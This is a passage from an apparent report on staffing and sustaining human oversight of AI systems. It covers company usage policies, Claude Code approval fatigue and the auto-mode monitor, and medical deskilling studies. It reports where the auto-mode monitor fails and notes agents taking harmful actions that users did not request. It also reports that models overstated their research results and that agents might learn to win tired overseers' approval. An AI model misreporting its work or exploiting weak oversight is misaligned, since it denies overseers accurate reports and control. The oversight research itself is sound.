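The agency's decisions would fall under OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions, which covers essential government services, rather than its rule on licensed advice, since nobody needs a licence to decide a benefits claim. As of November 2025, the high-stakes rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* covered only "decisions". It now extends to transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or access to services. But OpenAI sets no qualification for the reviewer and doesn't define review, so if the technician opened each refusal and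 clicked "confirm", the agency could argue that it had complied. The rule on licensed advice is also loose, since a lawyer who helped to design a legal chatbot but never saw its answers might count as appropriately involved.

In the December 2024 version of its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, Google asked for "human supervision" of some automated decisions in high-risk domains. That phrase describes the technician's job at least as well as the officer's.

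Anthropic's policy has exemptions that matter to the agency. Where the law permits, nobody has to review a recommendation that is wholly favourable to the person, such as granting a public benefit. On a day with 300 recommended refusals and 700 recommended grants, officers would have to read only the refusals. At 40 files each, that takes eight officers instead of 25. They would have a chance to find the wrong refusals, including the one caused by back pay, but nobody would look for the wrong grants. Those cost the agency money, and they can also hurt applicants if the agency later demands repayment. (A reduced award or one with conditions doesn't count as wholly favourable, so an officer would still have to read it.)

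Internal summaries are exempt too, as long as they aren't the final recommendation. Suppose officers made every decision, and the agency used a model only to summarise bank statements. If the summary listed the March deposit as monthly income, the policy wouldn't require anyone to check it, and an officer who relied on it would still refuse the applicant. Anthropic can agree different restrictions with some government customers, so a public agency should read its contract as well as the policy.

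### How a company could enforce its policy

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they monitor use and can withdraw access. Anthropic may also warn customers or slow down their service, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. But neither policy requires customers to show evidence of their reviews, or mentions a customer who lost access because its reviewers were unqualified.

Either company would have difficulty finding out. Anthropic can detect that an agency is asking Claude for benefits recommendations, but not whether an officer reads the file afterwards in the agency's own software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly acknowledges that there may be later human review that Anthropic cannot observe when a customer's system appears to run without people. An agency with no real review could look the same from outside as one with 25 careful officers. An inspector should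 therefore not take continued access to a model as evidence that a deployer follows the policy, and should ask to see the reviewers' qualifications and files.

### Approving each action, or watching and interrupting

Reviewing recommendations one at a time becomes harder when the model is an agent working through many steps. An agent at the benefits agency might open an application, request a missing payslip, work out the applicant's income, write the decision and send the letter. An overseer could approve each step in advance, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

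Much of the data on what people actually do comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic looked at people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while for those with 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. They stopped the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.)

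Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every action and start watching for the moments that matter. That may be right, but other explanations are possible. Someone who approves each action can object at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. The experienced users must also have averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 between September and the study's publication in February, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

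Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which usually takes some judgment about the work. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user could often notice through operational monitoring alone. Some of the others had little to do with mistakes, such as when users had enough help to continue on their own. So the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show how many more mistakes the experienced users caught, if any.

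Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that wrongly and confidently counts back pay as income is unlikely to ask.

Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on very simple tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, so they were less often involved in the tasks that probably take the most skill to check. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. Someone who approved every action would see an irreversible one about once in every 125, which makes it easy to stop paying attention.

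These figures have limits. Claude made the classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. Nearly half the customers' agent actions were in software engineering, where a mistake is often easier to undo than one in a letter that has reached an applicant.

### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Many users no longer saw the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

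Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

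Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automated check it built to replace the prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so having a tester check every command as well would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

The commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers' main problem was probably inattention rather than a lack of knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how well people judge a command whose danger depends on the details of a project. It may also overstate how careless people are at work, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people.

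Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode also resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would leave the overseer with less to catch.

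Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the gap may come from differences in the people or their work.

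### What an automated check can't judge

Auto mode reads the user's instructions and the action that the agent proposes. It doesn't read the agent's explanation, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter flags potentially dangerous actions, and a slower step reasons about the flagged ones. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

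Auto mode does less well when the user's wishes are unclear. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes may not mean that it can overwrite the stored history of the code. Deciding what a vague request permits takes substantive judgment, and the user is usually the best person to decide.

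Anthropic accepts that auto mode can't replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and still recommends that people check these changes themselves. The testers' results suggest that an ordinary permission prompt is a poor way to get such a review.

Showing people a plan may work better than asking them to approve each command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Someone may reject a good plan because they have thought of something they prefer, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. Still, a plan gives the user a real choice about the whole task, and doesn't come up every few seconds. An organisation that wants judgment from its overseers should probably ask for it at a few important points and leave routine commands to an automated check.

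At the benefits agency, the agent should stop just before a refusal and show an officer the proposed decision together with the bank statement. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it might stop an agent from deleting the case database. But the letter refusing the applicant with the back pay would look like any other letter the agency had told the agent to send.

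### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see approval fatigue as part of a larger problem. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Overseeing an agent requires a person to keep track of what it is doing, question it, and know the field well enough to recognise a mistake.
2. Agents make this difficult, because they produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished.
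3. Overseers therefore fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent.
4. Since the agent does the work, overseers get less practice, and the abilities they need for oversight decline.
5. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may get better at producing whatever tired people approve.

The paper concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others.

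There is good evidence that overseers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, also documents heuristics for getting around the difficulties of oversight. Some shortcuts are reasonable. Passing a test is evidence that code works, if somebody has checked what the test covers.

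The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers who had already seen many prompts did worse, but they might have recovered by the next morning. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on a study, which they describe as initial evidence, that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Writing an essay is quite different from catching an agent's mistakes. Researchers could test the claim directly by planting errors in the same overseers' work over several months and comparing those overseers with colleagues who do the task without an agent.

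Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, which is slight evidence against the claim, because people who were simply losing their vigilance would presumably interrupt less. The finding is also relevant to an objection that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Claude Code's users clearly did adapt, in that many stopped approving individual actions. Whether they adapted well depends on whether they interrupted at the right moments, which can't be determined from Anthropic's figures.

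The step about training is the most speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. The loop is plausible, since they cite research in which users preferred models that validated them too readily. But they also mention a shift towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. To the extent that this happens, human approvals will affect training less, whether they are careful or tired.

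Even if only the claims about attention and shortcuts are correct, they justify several of the paper's remedies. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, and software can check whatever requires no judgment. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits when the agent's output is approved. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy requires this, so the person who started the agent can also review its work.

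### Agents in the companies' own research

AI companies face the same problem in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day a person worked in its research organisation. If those people only checked the agents' work, they would have just over two and a half hours to check each eight-hour day of it.

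Agents have also taken over some of the checking. OpenAI reported a notable rise between January and August in the use of agents to monitor runs, such as the long computations that train a model. In November it published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration*, in which success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Overall, agents completed 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, a figure also reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

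Watching a training run is largely operational monitoring. Someone has to notice when the run crashes or its measurements leave their normal range. If agents can do most of this, human overseers will increasingly have to supply judgment, and a person who can only monitor will have less to contribute. But at a 79% success rate, about one check in five fails. The figure doesn't distinguish missed faults from false alarms, and a missed fault could waste days of computing. A company would be wise to keep simple alarms that don't depend on an agent.

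In the September report, OpenAI says people still choose what to research, assess which ideas and findings deserve more work, and make decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure depends on automated judgment, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

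Research can run smoothly and still reach a bad result. Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally posed the questions rejected both results. An overseer who checked only that the experiments ran could easily have approved both results.

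Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated these results and would have misled a reviewer who relied on them. Epoch AI could compare the models' methods with a known human result, but reviewers of new research usually have no such result and have to examine the experiments themselves.

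Both studies are small, and two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, although they already knew of the human method. The studies are therefore weak evidence about how long agents will need human reviewers. They are better evidence that as long as people review agents' research, they should be able to assess the experiments and not just read the summary.

OpenAI's September report says little about who checks the company's models. It calls everyone in the research organisation a "researcher", including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, and doesn't describe the qualifications of the people who judge results or decide on deployment.

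The question also arises for outside evaluators, who test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This is compatible with Anthropic's rule for its customers, which requires a licence only where the law already does, but that rule also requires training or experience in the relevant field. Legislators could require this of evaluators too without creating a licence. For example, someone who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon should know enough biology to tell whether the model's instructions would work.

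## Choosing overseers and keeping their skill

Most of the rules leave deployers to choose their own overseers. The benefits agency could appoint benefits officers, who can decide an application without the system. It could also appoint people trained to detect AI failures, who couldn't decide an application themselves, or a mix of the two. Whichever it chooses, its overseers have to maintain their skills, and people who only review decisions get less practice at making them.

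### Three ways to staff oversight

Unlike the technician who watches a dashboard, a failure specialist can test the system on invented applications, compare how it treats similar households, and look for kinds of case that were rare in its training data. Suppose a specialist submits the same application twice, with and without a large deposit in March, and finds that the deposit alone changes the recommendation from "grant" to "refuse". The specialist now knows what the system reacted to, but needs an officer to judge whether the refusal is a mistake.

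| Staffing | What they can see | What they tend to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | A wrong decision in a file they read | Gradual change, and faults that show only across many files | Their time: 25 officers to read 1,000 files a day |
| People trained to detect AI failures | Stale data, drift, unequal treatment of similar groups, inputs that sway the system | Whether a particular decision is right | A few specialist salaries, plus somebody to judge what they find |
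| A team of both | Both kinds of fault, if they share what they find | Faults that each half assumes the other is checking | Officers, specialists and the time they spend talking to each other |

The best choice depends on what is likely to go wrong. Specialists may be enough for a system that controls water pressure, where the main danger is a malfunction. Experts may be enough for a hospital that uses AI in a handful of transplant decisions a month, because they can examine every case and a specialist's charts would have too few cases to show anything. The benefits agency needs a team, because it has to catch both wrong decisions and patterns across many files. One or two specialists would add little to the cost of 25 officers. (The officers are the expensive part, so an agency that wants to save money will be tempted to keep only the specialists.)

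A cheaper option is to give the experts a course on AI instead of using specialists. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025, tested physicians who had taken such a course. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the cases. The newsletter reports that physicians anchored to the AI's suggestions despite their training, and concludes that better education isn't the solution.

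That conclusion goes too far. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. It also tested general training, not training in how one particular system fails. Still, a deployer shouldn't assume that an expert with a 20-hour course can do a specialist's job.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

Experts are better than beginners at resisting wrong output, but they still accept a lot of it. The best-known evidence is from 2023, when Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by experience:

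| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right. A hospital that judged its radiologists by their results when the system was correct would therefore have little idea which of them could catch the system's errors.

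According to the review, these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to practice, because the AI product didn't exist. Its suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, while the benefits system is wrong in 5% of its cases.

Experts can also make the mistake of rejecting correct advice from an AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most of their errors were in one less obvious form of the disease, and these errors persisted even when the AI prompted the right diagnosis. An employer who chooses overseers for their willingness to disagree with the system may get more errors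 of this kind.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

In the mammogram experiment, the suggestions were wrong at a steady rate after the first ten. A deployer also needs to know whether its experts would notice a system getting worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians believed the recommendations they saw came from an AI system, but the researchers had set them by hand. The researchers told them that the system had scored 96% in validation. Its recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture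 of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they were less accurate than the system alone. After that they were more accurate than it, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers, but they were less accurate than physicians who had not yet seen its recommendation. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said so.

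Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the system's answer, and could then revise their own. The researchers expected this to help because the physicians would form an opinion before the system could influence them. The accuracy of these physicians' first answers stayed about the same throughout. But in the last block the system was always wrong, so every switch to its answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They switched often enough that their final answers in that block were 52% accurate, about chance, compared with 65% for the group that saw the system's answer first.

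A loss of confidence may explain this result. As the system got worse, the physicians who judged first became less sure of their first answers, even though those answers were as good as before. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may well conclude that the problem is their own hearing. Schlicker and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative. The gap between 52% and 65% may also be partly chance, since each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The safer conclusion is that judging first didn't protect them.

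Other research suggests that asking overseers to form their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation can help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. A deployer that uses this approach should check whether it works for its own task.

The heart-sound trial has several other limits:

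- Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were medical students in their final year, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced. Experience made no measurable difference, but a trial with 11 experienced doctors could easily miss one.
- The participants had a recording and a few facts about the patient. A doctor in a clinic could examine the patient and order another test.
- The system got worse quickly, and in the same order for everyone. Few real systems would go from 90% to 0% in 40 cases.
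- The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so nobody can tell how much of the result there came from the pictures and how much from the wrong recommendations.

Some of these limits may have made the trial's results worse than they would be in clinical work. But Schlicker and colleagues point out that real faults can be subtler than the one they created, and that doctors at work are often tired and rushed.

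### What a team could have noticed

The trial is a good argument for combining experts with failure specialists. Suppose that physicians working alone are right about 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Their first answers would then disagree with the system's as follows:

| System's accuracy | Disagreements per 10 recordings | Disagreements among 24 physicians (240 answers) |
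|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 72 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 108 |
| 50% | 5 | 120 |
| 0% | 7.5 | 180 |

A physician who disagrees with the system three times in one block and four or five times in the next can't conclude much, since chance could easily explain the difference. But a specialist who sees disagreements rise from 72 to 108 across the whole group has good reason to investigate, even without knowing anything about hearts. The specialist wouldn't know whether the physicians or the system had got worse, so an expert panel would have to examine some of the recordings.

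The specialist needs the physicians' first answers for this. Final answers would show a weaker pattern, because they don't record the disagreement of physicians who gave in to the system. At the benefits agency, officers could record their own decision on some files before they see the recommendation, and the technician could chart how often the two differ. This would be worth doing even if judging first never improved an officer's final decision.

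Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for finding malfunctions, since they can monitor many cases at once. Individual doctors may find it hard to correct their view of a system from experience alone. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

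### Teachers who thought an AI had marked the work

Experts may also treat the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise, a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and a list of which of the student's five answers were right. The fair mark was easy to work out from the list. It was 8 for students with four right answers and 2 for students with one. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the 5, and others that an AI had.

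When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had proposed the 5, and about 1.6 points if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

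A wrong refusal of benefits is similar to a harsh mark. If officers behave as the teachers did, they will be slightly more willing to let a wrong refusal stand when it comes from the system than from a colleague. But this effect, 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, is small compared with the error teachers left in place under either label. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been three points off, and on average teachers left about half of that error when the mark was too harsh and over 60% when it was too generous. Some may not have accepted the checklist as the only standard, since several commented that marks should take account of things like illness and learning difficulties. Even so, they were experts correcting an obvious error, with the evidence in front of them and only one exercise to mark.

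The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. The experiment gives employers some reason to test such people before relying on them to oversee an AI system, even though they might seem a natural choice. Nothing in the experiment suggests they would be better at it than others.

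### How reviewers lose the skill to review

Officers learn to recognise back pay by deciding applications. They read statements, telephone applicants and find out from appeals when they were wrong. Once a system recommends a decision for every file, they do less of this. The agency may still count them as experts long after they have lost some of their expertise. In 1983, Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants, where experienced operators might lose their skill after years of watching automatic control.

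The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and those who find them in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 these centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

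The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Allowing for chance, the fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The physician Robert Wachter told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI.

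But the researchers didn't assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so something else may have changed between the two periods. They mention several possibilities themselves:

- Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.
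- The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. If their earlier rates were partly luck, some of the fall would have happened anyway.
- The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas that doctors found per examination hardly changed.

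After the AI system arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials have exaggerated AI's benefits because they compared doctors using AI with doctors whom AI had already made worse. Another explanation is that adenomas were harder to find in the second period, with or without AI, and the study can't rule out either explanation.

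It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to its help. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that people redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. A doctor whose AI system watches for growths might concentrate on making sure the camera reaches every part of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the system is absent or misleading. An overseer needs those skills all the time, since any output might be wrong.

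### Later colonoscopy studies

Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rougher indicator than adenoma detection because doctors estimate the size by eye.

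| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade after doctors stop using AI.

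Their study doesn't rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to weaken their skill.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline during that time. Doctors with high detection rates improved, perhaps because they learned from the AI, but doctors also tend to improve with time. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), the team says that studies of skill loss differ too much in period, participants and methods to allow definite conclusions.

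The Polish result is a reason for deployers to measure how well their overseers work without AI, but it doesn't establish that using AI destroys expertise. The studies also concern a visual search that doctors perform many times a week. An officer's knowledge of benefits law might fade more slowly, or it might go out of date faster, because the rules change and the officer no longer has to look them up.

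### Trainees who never learn the task

People who start work after a system arrives may never acquire the skill. In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will wait for the AI's markings instead of learning to search the bowel wall systematically. Trainees would then miss some growths that the system doesn't mark.

Trainees' results can hide this problem, because AI helps them while it is switched on. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) found this benefit in a review of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also improved with AI, from 31.9% to 39.5%. When the AI was removed, they did about as well as before they had used it, after adjusting for differences between patients. A supervisor who saw only the earlier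 improvement could have mistaken it for fast learning. Each of these doctors had done at least 100 examinations before the study, so they weren't beginners, and some did very few in the last phase.

However, a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, cited in *Reply to Henry and East*, reports that using AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The study looked back at past cases and didn't assign trainees to AI at random, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

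Some old skills may not be worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because the technology can now deal with many of those complications.

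This argument works well for surgery but less well for oversight. Surgeons could do without open surgery because they had another way to fix the problem and could see whether it had worked. An overseer who can no longer decide a case can't tell whether the system decided it correctly. If the system becomes so reliable that nobody needs to check it, the loss won't matter, but then the organisation shouldn't claim that human judgment is protecting anyone.

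The benefits agency could lose its expertise in five years if five of its 25 experienced officers leave each year and their replacements have only ever reviewed recommendations. By then, nobody there would have decided applications without the system. The agency could prevent this by having new officers decide applications unaided for their first six months, with an experienced colleague checking their work. Hospitals have begun to consider trainees before they introduce AI. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that the American health system Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it.

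### What pilots' practice can teach overseers

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying on an ordinary airline flight. In the United States, pilots generally can't carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. Airlines also test pilots in simulators, and since 2013 the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

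Evidence suggests that pilots need the practice. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which excessive automation diminished pilots' manual skills. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If overseers are similar, an officer who has reviewed files for years might still process them fluently but be slower to realise that something in one is wrong.

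Pilots practise mainly so that they can take over when the autopilot can't continue, but a benefits officer overseeing an AI system has to recognise a wrong decision while the system appears to be working normally. Practising without the system helps with this only if it also maintains the officer's ability to judge a case.

### Scheduled work without the system

The closest equivalent to manual flying is to switch the system off part of the time. Van de Sande and colleagues propose this for colonoscopy, either in routine work or in simulation, and recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence for trainees. Bainbridge had already suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical.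 Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

Nobody in this exchange offers a trial showing that scheduled sessions work, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After the AI system was introduced, the doctors in that study still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule, but their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, switching it off on some days wasn't enough to prevent the decline. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their results did not decline.

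Practice may preserve skill better when it comes with feedback. A pilot who drifts off course while flying by hand can see it on the instruments within seconds, but a doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out for years, if ever. So an overseer's practice should probably include cases with known answers. The benefits agency could give officers closed files that an appeal body has decided, with the outcome removed, then show them the correct decision.

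The agency could also have each of its 25 officers make an initial decision on four of their 40 daily files before seeing the recommendation. That would produce 100 independent decisions a day, including about five on files where the recommendation was wrong. The officers would practise on current cases, and the technician would get the figures for the disagreement chart. Applicants would still benefit from the system, because the officers would see its recommendation before making a final decision. This matters in medicine too, where withholding a helpful AI system so that doctors can practise could harm patients. Judging first takes extra time, and Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit from it in their trial, but they suggest that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

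### Rotation

Under rotation, overseers spend some weeks reviewing the system's recommendations and others doing related work without it. A benefits officer might move between reviewing recommendations, working on hardship claims that the system doesn't handle, and preparing appeals. Appeals would be especially useful because the officer would see which decisions were wrong and why.

The evidence for rotation is indirect. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after a period with AI, which is compatible with the idea that time away from a system restores whatever people lose, but the study didn't test rotation. Rotation also interrupts long stretches of repetitive review. In Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after seeing many harmless ones. A change of task might help with that, but it might also just bring in someone less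 familiar with the system, so an agency that tries rotation should compare officers' results before and after a move.

### Training on known wrong cases

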